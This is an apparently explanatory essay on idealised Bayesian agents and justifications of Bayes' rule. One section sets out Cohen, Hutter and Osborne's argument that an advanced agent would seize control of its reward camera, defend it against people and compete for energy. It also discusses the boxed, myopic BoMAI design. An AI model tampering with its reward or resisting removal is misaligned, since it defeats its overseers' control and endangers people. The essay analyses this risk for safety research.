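In the earlier example of two slot-machine arms, A pays 0.6 and B is equally likely to pay 1 every time or 0 every time. Over ten rounds, an agent that knew which kind B was would collect 10 or 6, for an average of 8. The Bayes-optimal agent expects 7.7, so its regret is 0.3. A crude rule that uses no probabilities is to pull each arm twice, then stay with whichever paid more. This rule collects 9.2 if B always pays 1 and 4.8 if B always pays 0, so its average is 7 and its regret is 1.

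| Rule | Regret after 10 rounds | Regret after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Try B once and keep it if it pays (Bayes-optimal) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pull each arm twice, then keep the better one | 1 | 1 |
| Always pull A | 2 | 200 |

The crude rule does worse than the Bayes-optimal agent, but its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whereas the regret from always pulling A stays at 0.2 per round. Kosoy claims that for any algorithm that deserves to be called reinforcement learning, regret per round must vanish in the long run for some natural prior. She thinks this also holds for the algorithms that train deep neural networks, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior for them or how quickly the regret falls.

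A benchmark of this kind depends on the prior. If the prior probability that B is good is 0.1 and there are only ten rounds, always pulling A becomes the best of the three rules. Kosoy raises this difficulty in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible universes, but it isn't obvious why it should do well in the one we live in. She therefore wants guarantees that hold in each environment separately, and treats AIXI as a starting point with known gaps. One gap is that AIXI values only what it observes, whereas a person can care about how many people have malaria without seeing them. Another is that the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. Part of her response to this second gap is infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which hypotheses can leave some questions open.

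### The ideal as a design target

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who later founded LawZero, proposes building something close to the ideal. He first asks whether enough computing power would help anyone design a provably safe AI, then looks for an approximation that gets safer as computing power grows.

He worries that ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation of the data when many fit equally well, so the resulting system can be confidently wrong about something that matters. In his proposal, the AI gives every hypothesis a prior that decreases with the length of its description, updates on all the data, and keeps track of every hypothesis still plausible. Before acting, it searches for a plausible hypothesis on which the action would cause serious harm, and it rejects the action if it finds one.

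Suppose three hypotheses about a new drug have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and only the least probable one predicts that the drug will kill patients. A system that relied only on the most probable hypothesis would approve the drug. Bengio's system multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of harm if that hypothesis is true, and compares the result with a threshold. The least probable hypothesis scores 0.02, so with a threshold of 0.01 the system rejects the drug.

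The threshold has to depend on how many hypotheses there are. If fifty hypotheses each had a probability of 0.004 and each predicted deaths, the total risk would be 20%, but none would reach the threshold.

No computer could carry out the full calculation, so Bengio would train a large neural network to estimate the probabilities. He worries most about plausible hypotheses that the network misses. Sampling from the network won't reveal them, because it gives them almost no probability. He suggests searching a wider range of hypotheses than the network would sample, and training it on the theories in the scientific literature, so that any it still missed would be ones that people had missed too.

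This use of the ideal assumes nothing about what other AI systems are like, so it avoids the main weakness of Cohen's argument. But it requires that the correct explanation be on the list and that the approximation errors be measurable. Bengio's post proposes research on these problems and does not present a finished system.

### An agent that takes control of its own reward

The method is best judged by its results, such as the argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards would try to take control of how it receives them. Ring and Orseau had reached a similar conclusion in 2011, proving that several kinds of AIXI-like agents would seize direct control of their own inputs. *Communications of the ACM* compares these agents to laboratory rats in the 1950s that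 pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains and stopped eating.

Suppose a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that perfectly measures how well the world is going. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The designers want the agent to improve the world. But all the agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. The box hypothesis is that its reward is the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that its reward is whatever number the camera records.

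The argument from here to the conclusion needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at coming up with hypotheses about its environment, so it will think of the camera hypothesis.
2. It understands what learning is worth and what it costs, and acts on that understanding.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other is cheap, whichever is true.
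5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough ways to act. There is therefore probably some way to gain lasting control of the reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win. Here the opponents are the people who would want to stop it.

To test the hypotheses, the agent can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.3, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.3 and the camera hypothesis predicts a reward of 1. The program reads the number from the camera's image, so the agent receives 1, and Bayes' rule eliminates the box hypothesis. The designers can't correct this by sending a different reward, because every reward they send goes through the camera and so agrees with the camera hypothesis.

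The agent's best plan is now to keep the card in place and stop anyone from removing it. Even if the agent is 99.9% sure of keeping control, more energy and better defences could make it slightly surer, and it has no other use for them. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for resources such as energy. People would lose that competition and have no energy left to grow food. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would probably not survive if such an agent were deployed.

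AIXI has the first two properties by definition and probably has the third, since programs for the two hypotheses should be of similar length. The paper's argument requires only that a real agent have these properties to a sufficient degree, not that it have unlimited computation. This seems a much better way to use an ideal than asserting that real agents will resemble it, because a critic can examine each property separately. The last two assumptions have nothing to do with Bayesian reasoning, and no theorem about AIXI supports them.

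A designer can also try to make one of the assumptions false. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss approaches including imitation learning, risk aversion and myopia, where the agent cares only about the near future. The earlier paper by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter develops a myopic design in detail. Its agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises reward only for the current episode, which ends if the operator opens the door. By the time anything BoMAI has said could affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it is maximising, so it has no reason to seek power there.

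The paper proves that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor would, while consulting the mentor less and less often. Like AIXI, BoMAI cannot be run, and the proof assumes that the true environment is among its hypotheses. The paper expresses the hope that designers of practical systems can borrow the room and the short horizon.

### Whether reward is the goal or a signal

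A commenter on AIXI Labs' announcement thinks that the camera argument is mistaken about what reward is for. Designers use reward as a signal to get the behaviour they want, so a learning method is useful to them only if the agent learns that behaviour from the signal. AIXI solves a different problem, in which reward itself is the goal, so the commenter is not surprised that agents like AIXI ignore what the designers meant by it.

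In practice, the commenter says, developers first train a system on a large body of data and then reward it over short episodes, which they can judge fairly easily, through a fairly secure reward channel. They have kept doing this because it conveys what they want, and he expects them to move to longer tasks only if it continues to do so. He thinks a better model would be an assistance game, in which the agent has to work out what a person wants and help them get it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also consider assistance games, but he objects that they combine a learner of unlimited ability with a very crude human signal. He adds that people know their senses stand between them and the world, yet still manage to learn what other people want.

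A different objection is that AIXI's designer writes down its goal, whereas nobody writes a goal into a trained network. Inner alignment is the match between the goal that training rewards and the goal the trained system ends up with, and a commenter on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* says that AIXI does not account for it. *Reward Function Design* describes how these goals can differ. In many reinforcement-learning systems, one component learns to estimate how good a plan is, and the system chooses plans using this estimate instead of the true reward. Training brings the estimate close to the reward in familiar situations, but an inventive plan leads to unfamiliar ones, where the estimate may be wrong. Such a system might never try to hold a card in front of the camera. It might pursue something else that nobody intended, which could be just as dangerous, but the camera argument wouldn't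 predict it.

Wyeth replies that AIXI can go wrong in a similar way. It has to learn what causes its rewards, and if its prior gives too much weight to a false hypothesis about the cause, it may act for a long time as though it had the wrong goal. He also expects practice to move closer to the theory. Developers want systems that work for weeks and keep learning, so they will probably update them on rewards many times during a task, and may show them the rewards directly. A competent system that has learned from reward on a huge range of tasks would then have every incentive to pursue reward.

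Wyeth admits that a system might pursue something other than reward. Deployment could remove the mechanism that let the system learn from rewards, for example, or the system might always have pursued a proxy that matched reward only until circumstances changed. He has come to worry less about the proxy, because he doubts that a change as trivial as a new calendar year could break a system's goal without also breaking its abilities.

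Wyeth's reply works much better for systems that are still learning from reward than for systems that have stopped. A system whose abilities fail will see its plans fail and can learn from that, but one whose goal has drifted may see all its plans succeed, so only further rewards would correct it. The signal objection doesn't weaken the camera argument for agents that pursue reward, but someone still has to show that training produces such agents.

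### Blockhead and the Carnot engine

Richard Ngo's objection in *Against strong bayesianism* applies to the whole method. He borrows the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about Blockhead, a machine that consists only of an enormous lookup table. In Ngo's version, the table lists the best possible action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. Blockhead would behave exactly like an ideal superintelligence for a million years.

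Nobody would study Blockhead to learn about advanced AI, partly because of its size. If it received one bit each second, its lookup table would need about $10^{90}$ entries to cover the first five minutes, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ngo cares more that Blockhead gets every answer right without doing anything like thinking. He concludes that an "idealised version" of a process can be a different type of thing altogether, and he thinks this is true of a Solomonoff predictor. He warns that people find such ideals attractive partly because they can prove theorems about them.

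In reply, one reader compared Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics. Thermodynamic equations don't by themselves make a car engine more efficient, but a good engine designer knows about the Carnot engine, and the reader would expect a good AI designer to know about Solomonoff induction. Another reader objected sarcastically that Ngo's reasoning would also rule out linear approximations and most of statistics. Ngo answered that he didn't know a general rule for telling useful abstractions from useless ones. But he said that when no abstraction has yet proved useful for a subject, it is easy to overrate the best available mathematics, because proofs are the only thing that looks like progress.

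The Carnot comparison is helpful because it shows what an ideal has to provide. The largest fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work depends on just two temperatures, measured from absolute zero:

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

The Carnot engine is useful because it sets a limit on the efficiency of every other heat engine. It would be useless in a car, since it reaches that limit only by running infinitely slowly and so delivers no power. But it tells a designer that an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can never be more than 50% efficient. If the engine's measured efficiency is 35%, the designer knows it can rise by at most 15 percentage points.

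Like the Carnot engine and unlike Blockhead, Solomonoff's predictor sets a limit, because no computable predictor can beat it by more bits than the length of that predictor's program. But an engineer can calculate the Carnot limit from two temperatures, whereas nobody can compute how well Solomonoff's predictor would have done on a language model's test text, so nobody can say how much the model could still improve.

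AIXI also has more internal structure to study than Blockhead, because it weighs hypotheses and compares plans, and the camera argument is about both. Ngo's objection is strongest for questions about how a limited mind thinks of a new hypothesis or decides what is worth thinking about. AIXI never has to do either, because it starts with every hypothesis and computes everything.

### When a limit tells us about finite cases

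Michael Weisberg's "Three Kinds of Idealization" (2007) distinguishes three practices that scientists tend to call simply "idealisation". In Galilean idealisation, scientists distort a system to make it manageable and expect to remove the distortion later, for example by ignoring friction at first and then adding it back. In minimalist idealisation, they include only the factors that make a difference to what they want to explain, and don't plan to add the rest. In multiple-models idealisation, they use several models that contradict one another, because no single model serves every purpose.

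AIXI's defenders use it in all of these ways. Hutter treats unlimited computation as a Galilean idealisation, which he removes in AIXI*tl* by limiting computation time and program length. Wyeth's modest stance is minimalist, so the test is whether the factors it omits make no difference. In the camera argument, omitting computing speed seems harmless as long as the agent is clever enough to think of the card, but omitting how training shapes a system's goals does not. Wyeth also uses AIXI as one model among several when he compares it with rival frameworks by how much access each gives a designer to an agent's inner workings. For that purpose, AIXI only has to be useful in some respect.

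A Galilean idealisation is safe if the answer for the real system approaches the answer for the ideal as the distortion shrinks. This doesn't always happen. Suppose a staircase runs between opposite corners of a square with 1-metre sides. As the steps get smaller, the staircase gets as close as you like to the diagonal, which is about 1.41 metres long. But the total length of the steps is always 2 metres, so using the diagonal to estimate it gives an answer about 0.59 metres too short, however small the steps are.

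Sterkenburg finds this kind of gap in Solomonoff induction. The predictor is attractive because it learns every computable pattern, but Putnam's argument shows that no computable approximation can do this, however much computing power it uses. So getting closer to the ideal can't guarantee any of what made it attractive. The advice to approximate it also leaves open which approximation to prefer, and which of the infinitely many versions of the predictor to approximate, since each programming language gives a different one.

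He also doubts that it means anything to describe machine learning as progress towards Solomonoff induction. Any prediction method that a computer can run would count as an approximation under some choice of programming language and limits, so the description would fit the field whatever methods it had developed. He thinks all that remains is the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?"

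A defender could give the claim some content by choosing an ordinary programming language in advance. But Sterkenburg points out that this choice would need its own justification, which would look very much like an argument for a particular set of assumptions about the world. He would prefer researchers to study the assumptions their learning methods already make. As an example, he cites a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, which found that neural networks with random weights favour functions that a standard compression method can describe briefly. He finds this result interesting, but thinks that calling it an approximation to Solomonoff's prior adds little.

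This criticism is a serious problem for using Solomonoff induction to explain why neural networks work or to guide improvements to them. It weakens the camera argument much less, because that argument only requires an agent to consider two hypotheses and doesn't assume the agent can learn every computable pattern.

Wyeth expects statements about AIXI to hold for real systems only approximately and in the long run, if they hold at all. He therefore hopes to transfer only safety guarantees that would survive a constant-factor error. He thinks an error of that size would probably ruin an attempt to give a machine human values.

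## What an agent loses by departing from Bayes' rule

AIXI can be worth studying even if no real agent ever resembles it. But the claim that agents converge toward Bayesian reasoning requires that an agent loses something by departing from it, because otherwise nothing will push the agent toward it. The example of the two urns is simple enough for us to calculate that loss exactly.

A Bayesian agent's credence in H, that the ball came from the mostly red urn, starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 after a red ball or 0.2 after a blue one. A second agent accepts all the same probabilities, including 0.8 for H given a red ball. It plans to move to 0.2 after a blue ball, as the Bayesian does, but only to 0.6 after a red one. Its credences are coherent both before and after the draw, so any fault must lie in how it updates.

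### Three bets and a certain loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose the agent treats its credence in H as a fair price, in pounds, for a ticket that pays £1 if H is true. A bookmaker can then offer it three trades:

1. Before the draw, the agent pays £0.80 for a ticket on H that counts only if the ball is red. If the ball is blue, it gets its £0.80 back. It considers this fair because its credence in H given a red ball is 0.8.
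2. Also before the draw, it pays £0.10 for a side bet that returns £0.20 if the ball is red. This is fair too, because its credence in a red ball is 0.5.
3. If the ball is red, the agent moves to 0.6 and sells the first ticket back for £0.60.

| | Red ball | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on H | −£0.20 | £0 |
| Side bet | +£0.10 | −£0.10 |
| Total | −£0.10 | −£0.10 |

The bookmaker needs to know the agent's credences and its plan, but nothing about the urn that the agent doesn't know. If the agent had planned to move to 0.9, he would have bought the ticket from it for £0.80, sold it back for £0.90 after a red ball, and offered the same side bet at half the stakes. The agent would then have lost £0.05 whatever happened. The size of the loss depends on the stakes. In a similar set of three wagers in Talbott's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008), the agent loses two cents.

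The philosopher David Lewis wrote this argument as a course handout in 1972, according to his introduction to *Why conditionalize?* (Lewis, 2010), and Paul Teller published it in 1973 with Lewis's permission. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, that an agent with coherent credences that follows Bayes' rule is safe from every Dutch book of this kind. This is because the agent will sell the ticket after a red ball for exactly what it paid.

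One objection is that the agent can refuse the first trade if it sees the third coming. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, cites several proofs that an agent can update in a non-Bayesian way and still avoid Dutch books if it also follows a suitable decision rule, such as looking ahead before it bets. Douven adds that even a sure loss isn't decisive, because the agent may get something in return, as people do when they spend money at restaurants.

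A Bayesian can answer that refusing to trade doesn't remove the problem. When its credence is 0.8, the agent considers £0.79 a good price at which to buy the ticket, and when its credence is 0.6, it will consider £0.61 a good price at which to sell it. To avoid the loss, it has to ignore one of these judgements, so one of its credences no longer guides what it does. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, states the argument without bookmakers. The agent faces two decisions, one before the evidence and one after, and its credences lead it to a pair of choices that is certain to leave it worse off than some other pair would. This is like a money pump, which exploits inconsistent preferences instead of inconsistent credences. The theorem establishes that such a pair of decisions exists, but not that the agent will ever face them.

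Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, raises two further doubts. Losing money is a practical defect, and it is unclear why it should prove that the agent has reasoned badly about the urn. Also, Bas van Fraassen proved in 1984 that a similar book can be made against anyone who doesn't defer to their own future credences, even though refusing to defer is often sensible. Suppose you expect that after four drinks you will be 95% sure you can drive safely. Reflection, the principle van Fraassen's theorem supports, would require you to be 95% sure now, on the supposition that you will later be 95% sure. Some philosophers therefore distrust all Dutch books that run over time, while others look for a principled difference between the urn case and the drinking case. One difference seems to be that drink is not evidence. If the agent's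 move to 0.6 is a malfunction it can foresee, the agent still loses money, but its present judgement may be sound.

### From a plan to a posterior

Another limitation is that the argument applies only to agents that update by a rule fixed beforehand. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* points out that once the agent has seen the red ball, it can adopt a new credence in any way it likes without exposing itself to a Dutch book. The bookmaker has to place the first two bets before the draw, so he needs to know in advance which way the agent's credence will move.

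Pettigrew says one can get from the agent's plan to its conduct by assuming that the agent always knows what evidence it might receive, that it ought to plan a response to each possibility, and that it ought to carry out the plan. Philosophers have denied each of these assumptions, and Pettigrew himself has denied the last. He also describes an argument from dispositions. If an agent has a settled disposition to respond to evidence in a certain way, a non-Bayesian update reveals a non-Bayesian disposition, which the bookmaker can exploit just as well as a plan. This argument applies much better to a computer program than to a person, because anyone who can read a deterministic program can work out how it will respond to evidence.

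But an agent's disposition may not be deterministic. Suppose the agent might move to either 0.6 or 0.9 after a red ball. The bookmaker no longer knows whether the agent's credence will fall or rise from 0.8. Pettigrew proves that the bookmaker can't guarantee a profit as long as the agent's prior is a weighted average of all the credence functions it might end up with, each of which assigns probability 1 to the evidence that led to it. Here, weights of one third on 0.6 and two thirds on 0.9 give 0.8 after red. So the betting argument doesn't rule out a move to 0.6 if the agent might have moved to 0.9 instead.

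### Expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, ask instead which update an agent should expect to bring it closest to the truth. A simple measure is squared error. If H is true, a credence of 0.6 misses by 0.4 and has a squared error of 0.16. If H is false, it misses by 0.6 and has a squared error of 0.36. By the agent's own prior, H has a probability of 0.8 given a red ball, so it can work out what to expect from each credence:

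$$\text{at } 0.6:\quad 0.8 \times 0.4^2 + 0.2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.20$$

$$\text{at } 0.8:\quad 0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$$

No other credence does better than 0.8. A red ball comes up half the time, so before the draw, the agent's plan loses it 0.02 in expectation.

The result depends on how we measure error. If we used distance from the truth instead of squared distance, the agent would expect to do best by becoming certain of H, since a credence of 1 would have an expected error of 0.2 and a credence of 0.8 would have one of 0.32. Greaves and Wallace's result needs a strictly proper measure, which is one under which an agent with any given credence expects that credence, and no other, to be the most accurate. Squared distance and log loss are both strictly proper. Under log loss, moving to 0.6 instead of 0.8 after a red ball raises the agent's expected loss by about 0.13 bits.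 Philosophers have separate arguments for requiring strict propriety, but someone who rejects the requirement can reject the conclusion.

Douven objects that the right measure of accuracy depends on practical concerns. This may be true, but it gives the agent little reason to depart from Bayes' rule, which has the highest expected accuracy on every strictly proper measure. He also objects that the theorem covers only the next update, so some other rule might do better in the long run. But we can treat the results of the next 500 draws as a single piece of evidence. Updating on them one at a time with Bayes' rule gives the same posterior as updating on them all at once, so Bayes' rule also has the highest expected accuracy under the agent's prior after 500 draws, or after any other number.

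His other objection is harder to answer. The agent judges its plan by the credences it is about to give up. The accuracy it expects is also not guaranteed. If the red ball came from the mostly blue urn, moving to 0.6 leaves the agent with a squared error of 0.36 instead of 0.64. An agent whose prior badly misrepresents the world can expect an update to be very accurate when it will in fact be very inaccurate.

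In *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023), Pettigrew returns to an argument he developed with Hannes Leitgeb that judges the posterior itself instead of the plan. After the red ball, the agent strikes out the possibilities in which the ball was blue, and weighs what remains by its old credences, 0.4 for the mostly red urn and 0.1 for the mostly blue one. It then picks the credence $x$ with the smallest weighted error:

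$$0.4\,(1-x)^2 + 0.1\,x^2$$

This is 0.10 when $x$ is 0.6 and reaches its minimum of 0.08 when $x$ is 0.8. The agent no longer needs to have had a plan, but it still needs a reason to keep using its old credences after it learns something. Pettigrew assumes in his premise that it has one. Someone who doubted Bayes' rule because it ties the new credences to the old ones would probably doubt the premise too.

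The accuracy argument also covers the agent that might move to either 0.6 or 0.9, if we score such a plan by its average performance. A plan that picks 0.6 a third of the time and 0.9 otherwise has an expected squared error of 0.18 after a red ball, which is worse than 0.16. But Pettigrew points out that the agent could treat the value it moves to as a clue. If it thinks it is more likely to move to 0.9 when the urn really is mostly red, then the two moves may both be proper Bayesian updates on the ball and the clue together. He sees no argument that rules out this way of scoring. But there is a good reason to reject it for a machine that picks between the two values with a random number generator, because the generator has no connection with the urn.

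### What free evidence is worth

In the 1950s the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. A horse may have one probability of winning given its jockey and another given its jockey and much else, and both are correct relative to their evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered him in a 1967 note. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces versions of the same answer to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

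Good proved that an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Suppose the agent can accept or decline a gamble that gains 1 if H is true and loses 3 if H is false. Accepting is worthwhile only if the agent's credence in H is above 0.75. The table shows how much each option contributes to the agent's expected gain, calculated from its prior credences.

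| | Red ball | Blue ball | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0.1 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Always decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice for each colour | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

An agent that chooses without looking must make the same choice in both columns, so the best it can do is decline and get 0. An agent that looks first can take the larger number from each column. The proof of the theorem is just this observation in general form, that the sum of the largest entries is at least as great as the largest sum:

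$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

Here $j$ runs over the acts, $k$ over the possible pieces of evidence, and $f(j,k)$ is an entry in the table. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever evidence the agent sees.

The agent that moves to 0.6 still declines after looking at the ball, because 0.6 is below 0.75, so it loses the expected gain of 0.1 that the evidence offered. If the gamble gains 1 or loses 1 instead, the threshold is 0.5. Both agents' credences after red are above it, so both accept after red and decline after blue, and the agent that departs from Bayes' rule loses nothing. Pettigrew states the general result that, by the agent's own prior, no other deterministic rule does better in expectation than Bayes' rule in any decision, and every rule that departs from it on evidence the agent considers possible does worse in some decision.

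Free evidence can harm an agent that overreacts to it. Suppose the agent plans to raise its credence to 0.95 after a red ball, and the gamble gains 1 or loses 9. It will accept after red, although conditioning its prior on red gives only a 0.8 chance of winning and an expected value of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. Before the draw it expects to lose 0.5 by looking, so it should be willing to pay up to 0.5 to avoid seeing the ball. A Bayesian agent would never pay to avoid information, provided that looking and thinking use no resources and nobody else reacts to what it learns.

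How much an agent loses from a bad update depends on the decisions it faces. If it only ever has to choose at even odds, it may hold the wrong credence without losing anything. If it faces all sorts of odds, squared error measures its loss. Suppose someone offers it a ticket that pays £1 if H is true, at a price drawn uniformly between £0 and £1. After a red ball, its credence in H is 0.60 when it should be 0.80, so it makes a mistake only if the price is between £0.60 and £0.80, when it turns down a ticket worth £0.80. This happens a fifth of the time and costs £0.10 on average, for an expected loss of £0.02. In general, the expected loss is half the square of the gap between the two credences, which is half the extra squared error, so even an agent that doesn't value accuracy for its own sake has a reason to care about it.

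### What the agent has to know about its evidence

The theorems about plans assume that the agent knows which pieces of evidence it might receive, that it will receive exactly one of them, and that it will then be certain of that evidence. A draw from an urn meets these conditions, as do Pettigrew's examples of stepping on digital scales and asking an expert a yes-or-no question. Pettigrew suggests that anyone who doubts that the assumptions hold in general can apply the theorems only to such cases.

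Outside such cases, it may not be clear what the agent should update on. Suppose an assistant draws the ball out of sight. The assistant always announces a red ball from the mostly blue urn, but announces one from the mostly red urn only half the time. An announcement then has a probability of 0.4 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false, so the agent should raise its credence in H to two thirds when it hears one. If it updates only on the fact that the ball is red, it moves to 0.8 and is too confident, because it has applied Bayes' rule to the wrong proposition, even though that proposition is true and the agent knows it. An agent that doesn't know the assistant's habits can form credences about them, but the theorems don't protect an agent that has never considered that the announcements might be selective.

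Bayesians have relaxed some of the other conditions. Good's theorem applies only if the agent is certain of what it learned, but *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends it to an agent that only becomes more confident that the ball was red. Rescorla extends the betting theorem to measurements on a continuous scale, where each exact reading has a prior probability of zero and the usual formula would divide by zero. He considers his learner a superhuman idealisation, useful mainly as a benchmark.

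### What Cox, Joyce and Wald proved

Three other theorems often come up in defence of Bayesian reasoning, and people sometimes credit them with more than they establish about updating.

The physicist Richard Cox assumed in 1946 that a single number can measure how plausible a statement is, given some information. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. Under some further mathematical conditions, one can then rescale the numbers to obey the rules of probability. The conditions matter, because the computer scientist Joseph Halpern later found a counterexample with finitely many statements. Bayes' theorem is one of those rules, so H given a red ball must have a plausibility of 0.8. Our agent agrees with that, but Cox's theorem doesn't forbid it to use one set of plausibilities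 before the draw and a different one afterwards. To derive Bayes' rule, one must also assume that a reasoner keeps the same set throughout and changes only the information it conditions on.

James Joyce's 1998 argument concerns the accuracy of credences held at a single time. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in H and 0.6 in not-H has a total squared error of 0.52 whether or not H is true. An agent with 0.5 in each has a total of 0.50, so it is closer to the truth in either case. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every possible situation. He did not prove that coherent people are more accurate than incoherent people. Douven cites a survey of 125 academics on the usefulness of prostate cancer screening, which found no correlation between how well their credences conformed to Bayesian principles and how accurate they were. The most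 Bayesian respondent was also the least accurate.

Our agent's credences of 0.6 for H and 0.4 for not-H are coherent, so Joyce's argument doesn't rule them out. R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew's *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) extends the argument to updating by scoring an agent's prior and its plan together. If the plan breaks Bayes' rule, some other pair of prior and plan has a lower total error in every possible situation. In the urn case, one such pair starts with credences of 0.36 in the mostly red urn and a red ball, 0.09 in the mostly red urn and a blue ball, 0.16 in the mostly blue urn and a red ball, and 0.39 in the mostly blue urn and a blue ball. Its credence in the mostly red urn then moves to 0.65 after a red ball and 0.2 after a blue one. Its total squared error on these four possibilities, before and after the draw, is lower than our agent's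 whichever one is true, by between about 0.005 and 0.02. This pair also breaks Bayes' rule, so another pair beats it in the same way, and only pairs that follow the rule avoid this.

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, is the most useful of the three for judging an agent from outside, because it doesn't depend on the agent's prior beliefs. Wald defined a plan as a rule that maps each possible observation to an action, and judged it by its average performance in each state of the world. He called a plan admissible if no other plan does at least as well in every state and better in some. With finitely many states and under mild conditions, every admissible plan is one that a Bayesian with some prior could have chosen. With infinitely many states, some admissible plans may instead be limits of such plans.

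Suppose the agent's action is to announce a credence in H, and it pays the squared error. Its plan is to announce 0.6 after red and 0.2 after blue. For a Bayesian, the first announcement would require a prior of 3/11 and the second a prior of 1/2, so no single prior fits both. A Bayesian who started at 1/3 would announce 2/3 after red and 1/9 after blue, and would do better whichever urn it was:

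| Announcements after red and blue | Expected error, mostly red urn | Expected error, mostly blue urn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.256 | 0.104 |
| 2/3 and 1/9 | 0.247 | 0.099 |

But the agent could repair its plan without moving to 0.8, by announcing about 0.09 after blue instead of 0.2. Its plan would then match that of a Bayesian with a prior of 3/11, and no other plan would beat it in both cases. The agent would still have started with a credence of 0.5, and the bookmaker could still take £0.10 from it. Wald's theorem requires an agent's responses to different evidence to fit together, but not to fit its earlier credences or be sensible. For example, an agent that announces 0 whatever it sees has an admissible plan, because nothing can beat it if the urn is mostly blue.

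### Igor Douven's doctors

The theorems compare plans by the agent's own prior, or by whether some rival plan is sure to beat them. Douven compares update rules by running them. He was prompted by experiments in which people shifted their credences further toward the best explanation of what they had seen than Bayes' rule allows. One of his rules is designed to do the same. After each observation, it multiplies priors by likelihoods, as Bayes' rule does, then adds a bonus of 0.05 to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence so far and rescales. After one red ball from our urns, the products 0.4 and 0.1 would become 0.45 and 0.1, giving a credence in H of about 0.82.

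Douven tested this rule on coins with eleven possible biases, from never landing heads to always landing heads. For each bias he simulated 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses and recorded when each rule first gave the true bias a credence above 0.9. The bonus rule usually did so sooner, by nine tosses for a coin that always landed heads. Its average squared error was slightly higher for most biases, though never by a statistically significant amount. This is consistent with the accuracy theorem, which shows only that Bayes' rule has the lowest expected error when the frequencies of the biases match the prior. The theorem doesn't cover how soon a credence will cross 0.9, and a rule that exaggerates will tend to push a credence past 0.9 sooner, whether or not the favoured hypothesis is true.

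Douven's second simulation gives speed a practical value. In it, 200 doctors in an intensive care unit each treat 100 patients. A patient's condition has eleven possible values, one test result arrives in each unit of time, and the risk of death rises while the doctor waits. The right treatment lowers the risk and the wrong one raises it. A doctor treats the patient as soon as their credence in one hypothesis exceeds 0.9. A quarter of the doctors start out using Bayes' rule, and the others use one of three rules that reward good explanations, with bonuses of various sizes. After each round, the simulation keeps the half of the doctors whose patients had the best chance of survival and adds a copy of each.

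Douven ran this simulation 100 times, for 100 generations each, and the Bayesian doctors died out every time. The most common survivors used the rule from the coin experiment, with a bonus of about 0.01. In this setting, they would save about 14 more patients in every 10,000 than doctors using the next best rule. He tried many variations and never found one in which the Bayesians won. He is arguing against the claim that Bayes' rule is rational in every context, which a single counterexample would refute. He doesn't conclude that the bonus rule is always better.

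A Bayesian can object that the doctors follow Bayes' rule but don't choose by expected value. In one of Douven's settings, the right treatment halves the risk of death and the wrong one halves the chance of survival. Suppose a doctor is 85% sure of the diagnosis and the patient's risk is 0.5. Treating now leaves an expected risk of 0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.325. If the doctor waits until she is 90% sure, and the risk has meanwhile risen to 0.7, treating leaves an expected risk of 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.40. An expected-value maximiser would treat now, but Douven's doctors have to wait until their credence reaches a fixed threshold. The bonus helps them because it pushes their credences over that threshold sooner, when the threshold would otherwise make them wait too long.

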